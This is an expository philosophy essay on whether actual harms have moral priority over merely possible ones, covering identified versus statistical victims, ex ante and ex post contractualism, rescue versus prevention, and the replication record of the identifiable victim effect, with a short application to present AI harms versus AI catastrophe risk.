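# Whether actual harms have moral priority over merely possible harms, and what this means for AI risk

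## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

In moral philosophy, the priority of actual over possible harm is a view about whom to help when it is impossible to help everyone. In its simplest form, the view is that a person in pain now has a stronger claim to help than a person who may be in pain later. Many people accept something like this without argument. Governments and charities act on it when they spend more to treat sick people than they would to prevent the same number of people from getting sick. Some critics of work on AI catastrophe (an event in which AI kills or permanently disempowers a very large number of people, up to human extinction) also rely on it when they urge attention to people whom AI systems have already hurt.

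A *claim to assistance* is a person's moral ground for receiving help, and its strength depends on what that person stands to lose or gain. An *actual harm* is one that someone is suffering or has already suffered. A *risk of harm* is a chance, but not a certainty, that a person will suffer one. A *merely possible harm* may never happen to anyone. This last term is ambiguous because the doubt can be about whether the event will happen, who the victim will be, or whether the victim will ever exist, and an argument that works for one of these doubts may fail for another.

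### Five contrasts in one sentence

The plain statement combines five comparisons. The woman in pain has already suffered, while the man is only at risk. Her harm is also certain, it falls on a particular person rather than on someone who might be anybody, and it is happening now rather than later. The fifth comparison concerns existence, since she exists and some of the people a future disaster would strike do not exist yet.

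The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the vocabulary for distinguishing identified from statistical victims in 1968, according to *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki 2018). An *identified victim* is a particular person whom the rescuer knows will suffer or die without help. The identification can be very minimal, and the rescuer need not know the victim's name. A *statistical victim* is someone whose suffering or death we can expect, though nobody can say in advance who it will be. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (Daniels 2012) contrasts Jessica McClure, a child who fell into a Texas well in 1987 and whose family received $700,000 in donations, with the children who will fall into wells next year if the wells are not properly capped.

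In the well, all five contrasts line up. Elsewhere they come apart.

| Case | Suffered yet? | Certain? | Victim identified? | When? | Victim exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An injured child stuck in a well | yes | yes | yes | now | yes |
| A named patient with a 1 per cent risk of a fatal relapse | no | no | yes | later | yes |
| 100 workers in a field where a mine will injure one of them | no | yes, for someone | no | soon | yes |
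| Townspeople whom bad water is making ill, with no record of who they are | yes | yes | no | now | yes |
| People born next century beside a plant that will leak radiation | no | yes, for whoever lives there | no | later | no |

Only the child is on the favoured side of every contrast, and people who find the claim obvious have someone like her in mind. The named patient is identified but faces only a small risk. In the mined field case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Sophia Reibetanz, someone is certain to be injured but nobody knows who.

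The sick townspeople show that a preference for identified people can work against people who are actually suffering. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (2015) describes a stronger inclination to help people identified as being at high risk than to help people who will suffer, or already suffer, a similar harm but have not been identified. This inclination can lead people to help someone who is still healthy rather than someone who is already ill.

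Żuradzki describes a case in which almost the only difference between two victims is that one of them is identified. Five women are in danger. If nobody acts, Alice and one of the other four will die. A rescuer can save either Alice or the other woman who would have died, without knowing which of the four she is. Either choice is certain to save exactly one life, so any reason to choose Alice must come from our being able to identify her.

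Żuradzki also separates two kinds of ignorance. In the first, a particular woman would have died, but we cannot find out who. In the second, there is no fact about who would have died, as may be true after a mass vaccination of which people would have died without the vaccine. Żuradzki uses "statistical" only for the second situation, but knows of no psychological experiment that has distinguished the two.

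### How much priority?

People who agree that actual sufferers come first may still disagree about how much priority those sufferers should get. We can compare their positions using a case in which both harms are deaths, so that neither is more serious in kind. Treatment will save a dying woman, but the same money would instead prevent some number of statistical deaths.

Someone who gives her *absolute* priority would accept any number of statistical deaths to save her. Someone who gives her claim *greater weight* would accept a limited number, which depends on the weight. At a weight of five, they would save her if that meant four statistical deaths, could choose either way at five, and would not save her at six. Someone who treats actual suffering as a *tie-breaker* would accept one statistical death to save her, but not two.

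These numbers are *expected deaths*, the number of people exposed multiplied by each person's probability of dying. Ten people who each have a one-in-ten chance of dying make one expected death. Nearly everyone would treat the dying woman before a man with a one-in-ten chance of dying, but this does not show that actual harm has priority, because an ordinary discount for probability explains the preference. The discount does not explain preferring her to ten such men, since the expected deaths are then equal. Anyone who still prefers her needs a further principle. A tie-breaker would be enough against ten men, but preferring her to eleven would require something stronger.

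### Measuring a claim before and after the event

On the *ex ante* view (Latin for "from before"), a claim is as strong as the difference an act makes to a particular person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome:

claim strength = (probability of harm without help − probability of harm with help) × size of the loss

The formula has no separate term for actual harm. Under the formula, someone who is already suffering has a claim to help only because of the suffering still to come. If a man's pain will certainly continue until someone stops it, the probability without help is 1, and he gets the highest score that a loss of that size allows. If his injury is over and no help can repair it, the two probabilities are equal and his claim to assistance is zero, though he may be owed something on other grounds.

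*If contractualism, then AMF*, a Rethink Priorities essay on charitable giving (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation), gives an example in which Amy has a 0.5 probability of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 0.01 probability. A rescuer can eliminate either Amy's risk or the risk to all 200 others, but not both. If the loss of a life is set at 100 units, Amy's claim is (0.5 − 0) × 100 = 50, and each of the others has a claim of (0.01 − 0) × 100 = 1. Amy's claim is therefore fifty times as strong as any other person's. But saving the 200 from their risk would prevent two expected deaths, while saving Amy from hers would prevent only half of one.

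The *ex post* view ("from after") measures claims by the harms people end up suffering, whoever they turn out to be, discounted by how unlikely those harms are. Suppose the 200 risks are independent. The chance that at least one of the 200 people dies is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. That person stands to lose a whole life, so the claim is worth 87, compared with Amy's 50. The chance of at least two deaths is about 60 per cent, so the second victim's claim also outweighs Amy's. The third victim's claim does not, because the chance of at least three deaths is only about 32 per cent. The rescuer has the same information as before but now considers who will die instead of whose prospects will improve.

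The mined field gives a clearer reversal, because one of the hundred workers will certainly be injured unless the mine is disarmed. Only one person, Z, can disarm it, and doing so will certainly give Z pneumonia. The injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia. Ex ante, Z's claim to stay out of the field has a strength of 1 × 1 = 1, which is ten times as strong as each worker's claim to have the mine disarmed, at 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. Ex post, the injured worker's claim is ten times as strong as Z's, because the worker loses 10 if Z stays out and Z loses only 1 by disarming the mine.

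The philosopher Johann Frick, whose ex ante theory Rüger (2018) examines in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, would say that "we know that someone will die" is a different fact from "there is someone whom we know will die". The ex ante view treats this difference as very important, while a defender of the ex post view thinks it mostly reflects what information we have.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends an intermediate position that discounts for objective risk, the chance that really exists in the world, rather than for our ignorance. Under that rule, it would matter whether the mine already lies in one worker's path, so that the victim is already determined but unknown, or whether nothing has yet settled who will step on it.

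### Jones and the World Cup

So far we have compared one claim with another, but often there are many small claims on one side and a single large one on the other. Which side has priority then depends on whether *aggregation* is justified, which means adding up many people's claims so that together they can outweigh one stronger claim.

The standard example comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones, a technician, is stuck to exposed wires in a television station's transmitter room and is getting very painful electric shocks. A bystander can stop the shocks by switching off the transmitter, but millions of viewers would then miss part of the World Cup final. Suppose Jones's agony counts for 10,000 units and each viewer's annoyance for one. Under unrestricted aggregation, the annoyance of 10,001 viewers outweighs his agony, so the bystander should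 leave him on the wires.

Scanlon thinks the bystander must help Jones however many people are watching, and most readers agree. He explains this with *contractualism*, the moral theory that an act is wrong if one cannot justify it to each person it affects, taken one at a time. The viewers therefore cannot add their complaints together. Each viewer can object only to a spoiled evening, which is less serious than Jones's shocks.

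Jones is an actual sufferer, but his case doesn't quite support putting actual sufferers first because, as Rethink Priorities points out, it contains no uncertainty. The viewers will certainly miss part of the match if the bystander helps, and Jones has priority because his burden is so much larger than anyone else's. Applying the case to risk requires treating a small chance of a great harm as a small harm. Rethink Priorities does this with Amy, who on this reasoning probably stands to the 200 as Jones stands to the viewers. This reasoning requires the ex ante view, which contractualists have not always held. In 1998 Scanlon asked people to weigh burdens while "leaving aside the likelihood" that they would fall on any given person, a passage that Żuradzki quotes and that many read as ex post. Scanlon has since changed his mind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most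 contractualists now favour an ex ante view or a hybrid. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) goes further and lists the development of a specific moral theory from the idea of justifiability among contributions that "may well have been mistakes".

A ban on adding people's claims together makes it hard to justify saving the larger group when each person's claim is equal. For example, five swimmers are stranded on one rock and one on another as the tide rises, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock. All six have the same complaint if they are left behind, so a strict contractualist seems to have to toss a coin. One way out is to let the lone swimmer's claim cancel one of the five, which leaves four claims unopposed. The lifeguard should then save the five, because tossing a coin would treat the other four as if they weren't there.

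Others relax the ban by accepting *partial aggregation*, the view that claims may be added up only if each is strong enough to be relevant to the strongest competing claim. Hart gives the usual illustration in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*: paraplegia is close enough to death in severity that many cases of it can outweigh one death, but no number of lost fingers can.

The view has an awkward consequence, which Joe Horton first pressed and Hart illustrates with hospital wards. Suppose four limbs balance one life, and four fingers balance one case of paraplegia. Then five patients about to lose a limb outweigh one who is dying, and in a separate ward, a thousand about to lose a finger outweigh a hundred facing paraplegia. If the wards are merged, the dying patient and the hundred facing paraplegia are on one side, and the patients about to lose limbs or fingers are on the other.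 The fingers no longer count, because a life is at stake. On the versions of the view that Hart thinks worth defending, the first side now wins, even though both groups in it lost when the wards were separate.

Hart replies that a dying patient's presence changes which other claims are relevant, much as a football team can win even though each of its players is weaker than his counterpart. This explains the reversal, but it is still odd that an administrator's decision to merge two wards should determine which patients the hospital treats.

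For risks, the practical question is where the threshold of relevance lies. Rethink Priorities allows that a thousand people who each have a 0.49 probability of death could together outweigh one person with a 0.5 probability. A probability of 0.01 may be too small to count against 0.5. Nobody has a formula for the threshold, and a danger that gives a very large number of people a small chance of death can matter enormously or hardly at all, depending on whether that chance is above it.

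### Why AI sharpens the question

AI systems have already harmed people. *A unified ontological and explainable framework for decoding AI risks from news data* sorted AI risk events in the news by type of harm and found psychological harm in 51 per cent, economic harm in 38 per cent and physical harm in 22 per cent (an event can involve more than one type). An AI catastrophe would do far more harm than all of this, but it has not happened. People disagree publicly about how to divide attention between existing harms and a possible catastrophe, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one part of this dispute with survey experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

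The terms used in that debate tend to merge the contrasts again. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, complain with some justification that companies and academics confuse "risk" with "harm", and then define risks as negative impacts that "will occur" and harms as damage that has already occurred. This separates the two by time and leaves out the uncertainty that makes something a risk in the ordinary sense. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) instead distinguishes "AI incidents", which are actual harms, from "AI hazards", which are potential ones.

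Present AI harms do not always have an identified victim either. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire et al., 2024) lists algorithmic bias, false information, the displacement of creative work and threats to privacy among present harms. It cites a preliminary study in which the language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. A patient who received worse care for that reason would have suffered an actual harm but would probably never find out. In the table above, this patient belongs with the townspeople and their water.

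An AI catastrophe is uncertain in different ways for different people. For people alive today, the uncertainty is about whether it will happen. If AI caused human extinction soon, everyone alive would be a victim, so we largely know who the victims would be, although nobody can now identify one person who will die while their neighbours survive. For later generations, it is also uncertain whether they will exist, since extinction would prevent them from ever living. Jecker and colleagues hold that people who never exist because AI wiped out humanity "are not wronged by never having existed". Even if that is right, it does not weaken the claims of the several billion people who already exist and would be killed.

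## A trapped miner: rescue at any cost, and the psychology behind it

In the 1968 essay that introduced identified and statistical lives, Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. He predicted that strangers would flood the post office with small change for her. But he expected hardly anyone to weep or send money if Massachusetts let its hospitals decline for lack of a sales tax and slightly more patients died. The economist Robert Frank, quoted on Econlib, similarly observes that communities often spend millions of dollars to save someone trapped in a mine, yet balk at $200,000 for a highway guardrail that would save an average of one life a year. The money spent on a $2 million rescue could buy ten such guardrails, which would save about ten lives a year.

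According to Frank, Schelling saw nothing economically irrational in this, because the community is buying different things. Most drivers tolerate a remote chance of a fatal crash, but few people can bear to leave a known victim to die. This explains what people will pay for, but not whether they ought to. The bioethicist Albert Jonsen's 1986 phrase "the rule of rescue" is now used both for what people will pay for and for what they ought to pay for. The rule gives people in immediate danger of death priority over everyone else.

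Kelleher (2013), in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, distinguishes the rule as a fact about people from the rule as a moral principle. As a fact about people, it describes how intolerable it feels to stand by while someone nearby dies. Oregon encountered this reaction when it ranked medical treatments by cost-effectiveness. The ranking gave surgery for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, both of which can kill, nearly the same priority as two minor treatments, because the surgery cost so much more. David Hadorn, who analysed the ranking, thought it had failed because of human nature, since people "cannot stand idly by" when they can see that an identified person may die and they have an effective way to help. As a moral principle, the rule needs more support than this, because someone can feel the impulse fully and still think that a health minister should resist it.

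### Hope's rescue party

Tony Hope, a professor of medical ethics at Oxford, discusses how the rule affected a committee that advised Oxfordshire's health authority on new treatments. The authority could afford roughly £15,000 for each year of life saved, and Hope compares two hypothetical treatments that both cost more. One is a preventive drug that costs £20,000 per year of life. Out of every 2,000 people eligible for it, 100 will die over the next few years without it and 99 with it. The other treatment costs £50,000 per year of life and probably cures patients who would otherwise have a greater than 90 per cent chance of dying within a year. A million pounds therefore buys 50 years of life through prevention or 20 through rescue. There can still be great pressure to pay for the rescue, because a patient who will die without treatment can go to the newspapers or to court, while nobody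 can know that they are the one person in 2,000 whom the drug would have saved.

Hope thinks the best argument for paying extra for rescue starts from how little prevention does for any one person. The preventive drug in his example lowers each person's risk of death from 5 per cent to 4.95 per cent. People often accept small extra risks for small rewards. Peter cycles along a busy Oxford road on Sunday mornings to buy a newspaper, and David cycles to a sick friend's house so he can post her job application. Neither is foolish, and if it is reasonable to run a small risk for a newspaper, it is surely reasonable to run one to help save a life. A whole population might therefore sensibly agree to give up some prevention so that dying people can have treatment.

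Kelleher shows how much can be lost this way. In a population of 300 million, lowering everyone's risk of dying from a disease from two in ten million to one in ten million prevents 30 expected deaths. But an average American also takes a one-in-ten-million risk of dying on an average car trip, perhaps for something as minor as a cupcake. Each person could willingly give up such a small reduction in risk, but if everyone did, 30 more people would be expected to die.

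Hope answers the argument for rescue with a thought experiment. A trapped miner will die unless a rescue party goes in after him. Parties of several sizes could get him out, and each member is safer in a larger party.

| Rescuers | Each rescuer's risk of death | Expected deaths among rescuers | Lives saved on balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
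| 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 | −1 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | −9 |

Anyone who has decided to help has a selfish reason to want others to join. Suppose 10,000 people have signed up and another 90,000 are thinking about it. If the 90,000 join, each of the original rescuers halves their own risk, and the expected deaths among them fall from two to one. But the newcomers add nine expected deaths. They may be willing to come, since a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is a small one to take to save a man's life, and if they do go, they too would prefer a larger party. An organiser who follows everyone's wishes therefore ends up with the largest party and about ten dead rescuers. In an earlier version of the case, Hope went up to a million rescuers, each with a 1 in 20,000 risk, and about 50 of them would die.

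This doesn't count against rescuing miners, since a party of 100 would get the miner out with an expected toll of only 0.1 deaths. The problem is choosing the party by the size of each person's risk, as the ex ante view encourages. If the loss of a life counts for 100 units, each rescuer has a complaint of 0.1 in the smallest party and 0.01 in the largest. A contractualist who compares these complaints one at a time seems bound to prefer the largest party, in which ten people die. On the ex post view, each of those ten loses as much as the miner would have lost, so the mass rescue is plainly a mistake.

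Hope asks us to imagine an army officer in charge of the rescue. We could reasonably criticise an officer who sent in 100,000 soldiers, and Hope thinks that even volunteers would need to know how many people were going as well as their own risk, because the number might change their minds. A health authority has less excuse than an officer with volunteers. When it pays more per year of life for kidney dialysis than for statins, which lower cholesterol, it is, without asking them, "effectively volunteering" the people who would have benefited from statins.

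Perhaps they would have agreed. Hope considers John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules for a society without knowing who they will be in it. The miner and his possible rescuers number 100,001. If nobody goes in, one of them dies, and if everyone goes in, about ten do. Someone with an equal chance of being any of them is about ten times as likely to die under the mass rescue as under no rescue, and would choose the party of 100 over either.

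### Where the mine differs from the hospital

Kelleher ends up on Hope's side about prevention but doubts that the miner gets us there, and raises three objections to the analogy.

Hope's rescuers take on a new risk, while patients who go without statins keep the risk they already had. Many people think harming someone is worse than failing to help them, so readers may condemn the rescue party for a reason that does not apply to the hospital. Kelleher is unsure how much this weakens the analogy. To find out, suppose 100,000 villagers already face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death from gas leaking out of the mine, and the authorities can either seal the leak or dig out the miner, but not both. Neither choice raises anyone's risk. If they dig out the miner, about ten people still die so that one can live, and most of what seemed wrong with the largest rescue party is still wrong. The objection therefore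 gives no reason to put the miner first, though it does succeed against Hope's talk of "volunteering" patients and may affect how much blame an official deserves.

Hope also writes as though the only reason to save the miner is that death is bad. Kelleher's counterexample is the film *Saving Private Ryan*, in which General Marshall sends soldiers to bring one man home from the Second World War because his mother has already lost three sons. Marshall might think it wrong to expect any mother to run a serious risk of losing a fourth, and if he is right, the mission could be justified even though it may lead to more deaths than it prevents. Kelleher uses the example only to show that there can be reasons for a rescue that a count of deaths leaves out, and does not defend the order itself.

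There might be an extra reason to favor rescuing a miner or a dialysis patient over prevention. One candidate, in the miner's case, is the horror of dying slowly underground. Hope replies that this is a reason to pay for relieving suffering, and that patients who need rescue do not in general suffer more than the people whom prevention would have saved. Another candidate is solidarity, since a society that lets an identifiable person die looks cruel. Hope answers that the statistical victims will also have grieving families, and that someone who lets several of them die because nobody can picture them yet is also callous, through a lack of imagination. Kelleher takes most seriously the idea that the person in the greatest danger has the strongest claim. After testing it with Norman Daniels's example of five tablets of medicine, Kelleher concludes that none of the accounts of claims under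 discussion supports choosing rescue when prevention would save more lives. The objection therefore leaves Hope's case incomplete, because a particular rescue may have a special justification, but anyone who wants to pay for that rescue has to say what the justification is.

Finally, Hope stipulates that ten rescuers in the largest party will die. But in real life, many people who would benefit from statins could lower their risk by the same amount with a better diet and more exercise. Kelleher imagines a vaccine that protects drivers in a crash just as well as a seat belt does, but only if they don't wear one. If everyone already wears a belt and merely finds it annoying, it would be odd to buy them the vaccine instead of curing a few people with a fatal genetic disease, who cannot cure themselves.

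Kelleher then withdraws most of this argument. Many patients who need rescuing now are ill because they did not reduce a small risk years ago, so the self-help argument can count against them too. It is also hard to blame people for ignoring a tiny risk when avoiding it takes effort. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose called this the "Prevention Paradox": a measure can save many lives across a population while barely benefiting any one member. People usually need some outside push before they act, and whether to pay for that push is the question at issue. Officials who tried to sort patients by fault would also probably make hasty moral judgements about them. The objection works when people are already protecting themselves, as the drivers are. It does not apply to air pollution, which nobody can avoid by living more healthily, and it barely applies to an AI catastrophe, from which private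 precautions would protect hardly anyone.

### Experiments on the identifiable victim effect

Someone can accept Hope's arithmetic and still feel that the miner must come first. Psychologists have usually explained this with the *identifiable victim effect*, a tendency to help a particular victim more than statistical ones. The effect is harder to demonstrate than it sounds, because a photograph or life story that identifies a victim also gives the donor other information about them.

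Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tried to remove the extra information. In a laboratory game, some participants lost their money, and those who kept theirs could give the losers a share. The participants who kept their money gave significantly more when the experimenters had already drawn the recipient's number than when they had yet to draw it. Small and Loewenstein then tested the same difference with donations to Habitat for Humanity, which builds houses for needy families. People gave more when they read that a family "has been selected" than when they read that one "will be selected", although in neither case did they learn which family it was. These experiments come close to Żuradzki's case of Alice, because the two recipients differ in almost nothing except that one has already been chosen.

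The best-known demonstration is a cruder experiment in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). The researchers paid people at a Pennsylvania university $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some saw a picture and short description of Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old girl in Mali. Others read statistics about hunger affecting millions of people in southern Africa and Ethiopia. The first of the four studies had 121 participants, half of whom first read a short lesson on how people react more strongly to specific victims. Participants who hadn't read the lesson gave an average of $2.83 for Rokia and $1.17 in response to the statistics, while those who had read it gave $1.36 and $1.26. The difference between Rokia and the statistics had a partial eta squared of 0.06, meaning it accounted for about 6 per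 cent of the variation in donations after setting aside what the other factors explained.

A second study, with 99 people, checked whether participants had taken the lesson as a hint to give Rokia less. Donations were no different when the lesson described people as reacting more strongly to individuals than when it described them as reacting less strongly to statistics. In the third, 159 people saw Rokia alone, the statistics alone, or both together, and gave $2.38, $1.14 and $1.43 respectively. In the fourth, 165 people first either solved arithmetic problems or answered questions about their feelings, such as what they felt on hearing the word "baby". Rokia then received $1.19 from those who had done arithmetic and $2.34 from those who had described feelings, but the two groups did not differ significantly in what they gave to statistical victims. Careful thought apparently reduced people's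 sympathy for Rokia without increasing their sympathy for the statistical victims.

But Rokia differs from the statistics in more than being identified. She is one child, with a face, and a donor might think $5 will make a visible difference to her and none to a famine. Small and colleagues acknowledge this "drop in the bucket" explanation but argue that it cannot account for all their results.

A more serious problem is that the effect is smaller in larger samples. In 2016 Lee and Feeley pooled 41 effects from 13 articles and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying the victim and helping, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.10. That is about a tenth of a standard deviation, or about 20 cents on the scale of the Rokia experiment, where the gap was $1.66. The correlation was 0.10 when the appeal identified a single victim and −0.09 when it identified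 a group. The effect was close to zero in the three studies with the most statistical power, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004.

Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same collection in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* and found moderate evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and omit null ones. After correcting for it, they estimated the average correlation at 0.002. The data were about 15 times as likely if the effect does not exist as if it does. They also ran a large replication of the Rokia research and could not reproduce the result. Other researchers reran a well-known Israeli experiment about sick children, this time with 1,835 Americans and hypothetical donations. Neither identifying the children nor asking for help for one child rather than eight made a detectable difference. Lake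 (2026) reports in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* that a review led by René Bekkers at VU Amsterdam now lists the identifiable victim effect among the findings that have failed, both in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results.

People may still feel more for an identified victim, even if they do not give more. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) reports experiments in which pictures and descriptions of a child strengthened participants' emotions but did not increase their willingness to donate. In one experiment, a letter from parents to a child who had died of cancer moved people more than a description of a hospital's work, but made them less willing to give.

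Communities still rescue trapped miners, and strangers did send money to Jessica McClure's family. The experiments, by contrast, concern donations of a few dollars to distant people whom nobody expects to die that day. But if identifying the victim changes donations so little when other things are equal, the urge to help in a real rescue probably comes mostly from other features of the situation, such as the urgency or the near certainty of death.

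### Does the explanation discredit the judgement?

A critic of the rule of rescue may argue that we favour the miner because we sympathise with him, and that we sympathise with him because we can picture him. Since whether we can picture someone has nothing to do with how much their life matters, the critic concludes that our favouring the miner is no evidence that he has a stronger claim. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it is meant to undermine a belief by showing that its cause has no connection with its truth.

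Sympathy can misdirect help. Loewenstein and Small describe how Americans gave so much blood after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that a large surplus was wasted, although demand had not risen. Donors earmarked much of their money for victims of the Indian Ocean tsunami, which may have reduced what was available for people left destitute by an earthquake in Pakistan months later. Small and colleagues allow that a charity with a poster child might direct its money badly and still do more good overall, if people would otherwise give nothing. The failed replications make that defence less plausible, because the poster child may not bring in much extra money.

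The same replications weaken the debunking argument. It starts from the factual claim that identifying a victim strongly affects what people are willing to do, and the best evidence for that claim has largely failed to replicate. An effect that is barely detectable among thousands of donors poorly explains a judgement as widespread and firm as the one about the miner.

Even if the effect were large, the moral conclusion would still need an argument. Evolution can explain why parents love their own children more than other people's, but that doesn't show that parents have no special duties to their children. Hope accepts that doctors may owe more to their own patients than to strangers. He objects that a health authority has no such relationship with the patients who need rescue, since it is responsible for the whole population. His argument is about what public officials owe people, which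 experiments on donors can't establish.

Small and colleagues describe the bias as treating victims inconsistently. They do not claim that people give too much to Rokia or too little to everyone else, since there is no correct amount to give to a stranger. Donors could become consistent by giving more to statistical victims or less to her. Participants who read the lesson gave her less, and average donations fell from $2.00 to $1.31. It would be strange to call this moral progress, since a starving girl got less and nobody else got noticeably more.

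The debunking argument also applies to our calm about the ten rescuers. If vividness makes our concern for the miner unreliable, a lack of vividness makes that calm just as unreliable, and someone who discounts the first feeling should discount the second. That leaves Hope's table and whatever principles we can defend without relying on either feeling.

The psychology can still help us check our intuitions. Suppose the organisers of the largest party publish the name and photograph of every one of the 100,000 rescuers before they set out. About ten of them will die, as before. Anyone who supported the rescue but changes their mind after seeing the photographs had supported it because they could picture the miner and not the rescuers. Anyone who still supports it must have another reason, most obviously that the miner will almost certainly die without help, while each rescuer has a 9,999 in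 10,000 chance of surviving.

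## Five tablets and a vaccine: does it matter how a risk is spread?

In Hope's mine, a larger rescue party spread the risk more thinly but also got more people killed, so we cannot tell whether spreading risk matters in itself. The philosopher Norman Daniels, in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, offers a case in which the expected deaths are equal and only the distribution of risk differs.

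A clinic has five tablets. Alice (not the Alice of Żuradzki's rescue) will die unless she takes all five. Five other people each have a 1 in 5 chance of dying of the same disease, and one tablet each would remove that risk. The clinic can treat Alice, which saves one life, or vaccinate the others, which prevents 5 × 1/5 = 1 expected death.

One expected death can result from risks that are spread in different ways. If the five risks are independent, the chance that all five people survive without tablets is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If the risks are perfectly correlated, for instance because all five people drank from the same possibly contaminated bottle, there is an 80 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 20 per cent chance that everybody does. It could also be certain that exactly one of the five will die, which Kelleher assumes to keep the discussion simple.

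| Relation between the five risks | Nobody dies | One dies | Two or more die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one person must die | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Independent | 33% | 41% | 26% | 1 |
| Perfectly correlated | 80% | 0% | 20% (all five) | 1 |

In another version Alice needs 1,000 tablets, and the same tablets would protect 1,000 people who each have a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths in the group is still one. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody in the group dies is about 37 per cent. If they are perfectly correlated, that chance rises to 99.9 per cent, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 people die.

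### Is Alice worse off?

Daniels believes that the clinic has a stronger obligation to treat Alice, because she is worse off than any of the five. He knows that many people don't share this intuition, so he also uses the version with 1,000 tablets. There, Alice is certain to die, while each of the others faces a danger they would hardly notice, and he expects most people to agree that the concentration of risk matters. But he gives it little weight, and says it may be so weak a factor that it only breaks ties.

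Kelleher asks what could justify stopping there. Suppose the clinic must choose between Alice and a million people who each have a 5 in 1 million chance of dying, so five will die if they are not vaccinated. If the strength of a claim depends on the size of the risk, Alice's claim was five times as strong as anyone else's in the original case and is 200,000 times as strong here. Anyone who favours her over the five because she has the strongest individual claim should favour her even more strongly over the million. Daniels would vaccinate the million, but he has no theory of why individual claims stop being decisive once the group's expected deaths exceed one.

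The bioethicists Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler have such a theory, because they deny that Alice's claim is the strongest. She is worse off now than any of the five, but one of them will be just as badly off. In their view, that future victim already has a claim as strong as hers. If the choice is between one death and another, the claims are tied and a lottery might settle it, but five deaths outweigh one.

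Kelleher thinks Brock and Wikler have misunderstood what a claim depends on. Suppose Alice has a 99 per cent chance of dying, a doctor ignores her to cure someone's headache, and she survives anyway. If claims depend on what will in fact happen, she never had a claim to treatment and the doctor did her no wrong, which is hard to believe. Or suppose each of a million people has a genuinely random one-in-a-million chance of dying in the next hour. Brock and Wikler would have to say that the number of strong claims among them depends on how many of them die in that hour.

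The ex post view escapes both objections when it discounts for improbability, as Otsuka does in *Risking Life and Limb*. Alice's 99 per cent risk then gives her 99 per cent of a full claim whether or not she gets lucky. We can work out before the hour starts that the chance of at least one death among the million is about 63 per cent. If the risks in the original tablets case are independent and a life is worth 100 units, this method gives the first victim a claim of 67, the second 26, the third 6, and the other two less than one unit between them. These claims add up to 100, the same as Alice's, though each is smaller than hers.

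Kelleher accepts that Alice has by far the strongest claim, but he denies that this settles what the clinic should do. He imagines two automatic guns, only one of which can be stopped in time. One will shoot a lone prisoner, and the other will shoot one of 1,000 prisoners, chosen at random. Kelleher can see no reason to stop one gun rather than the other, although the lone prisoner is otherwise certain to die and each of the 1,000 has a 99.9 per cent chance of living. If a stronger individual claim doesn't take priority even when one life is at stake on each side, he reasons, it certainly doesn't when more than one statistical life is at stake.

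He admits he is unsure how far we can rely on this intuition. The second gun is certain to kill somebody, whereas independent risks to 1,000 people might kill no one, so some of our indifference may come from knowing that exactly one person will die either way. His conclusion is also odd, because it gives the lone prisoner a claim 1,000 times as strong as anyone else's, and it is hard to see the purpose of such a claim if it can't even break a tie between one death and another.

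### A million children

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, describes the case that has most shaped the argument between the ex ante and ex post views. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine, and all the possible vaccines have drawbacks. The table uses a scale from Rüger, on which death is 0, full health is 10 and life with one paralysed leg is 8.

| Vaccine | Effect | Expected deaths | Each child's prospects |
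|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysing | Saves every child but permanently paralyses one leg | 0 | 8 for everyone |
| Random | Gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others | 1,000 | 9.99 for everyone |
| Genetic | Leaves 999,000 children in full health but does nothing for 1,000 whom doctors have already identified by their genes | 1,000 | 10 for 999,000 children, 0 for 1,000 |

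About 1,000 children will die if they get the random vaccine. In theory every child might survive, but the probability of that, 0.999 raised to the power of a million, has more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. Frick still thinks we should choose the random vaccine over the paralysing one, and the paralysing vaccine over the genetic one. He calls the children who would die because the random vaccine failed "luckless" and those the genetic vaccine cannot help "doomed".

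Ex ante, the first choice is easy, since the random vaccine improves every child's prospects from 8 to 9.99. With the genetic vaccine, the children's interests conflict. Each doomed child would lose 8 units by getting it instead of the paralysing vaccine, and each of the others would lose 2 by getting the paralysing vaccine instead. A contractualist compares these losses one child at a time, so the loss of 8 outweighs the loss of 2, even though 999,000 children would bear the smaller loss.

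On the ex post view, the random and genetic vaccines are about equally bad, because with each of them some child dies so that others are spared a paralysed leg. The paralysing vaccine is therefore better than either. A utilitarian would disagree with both views, because the units add up to 9.99 million for each deadly vaccine and 8 million for the paralysing one.

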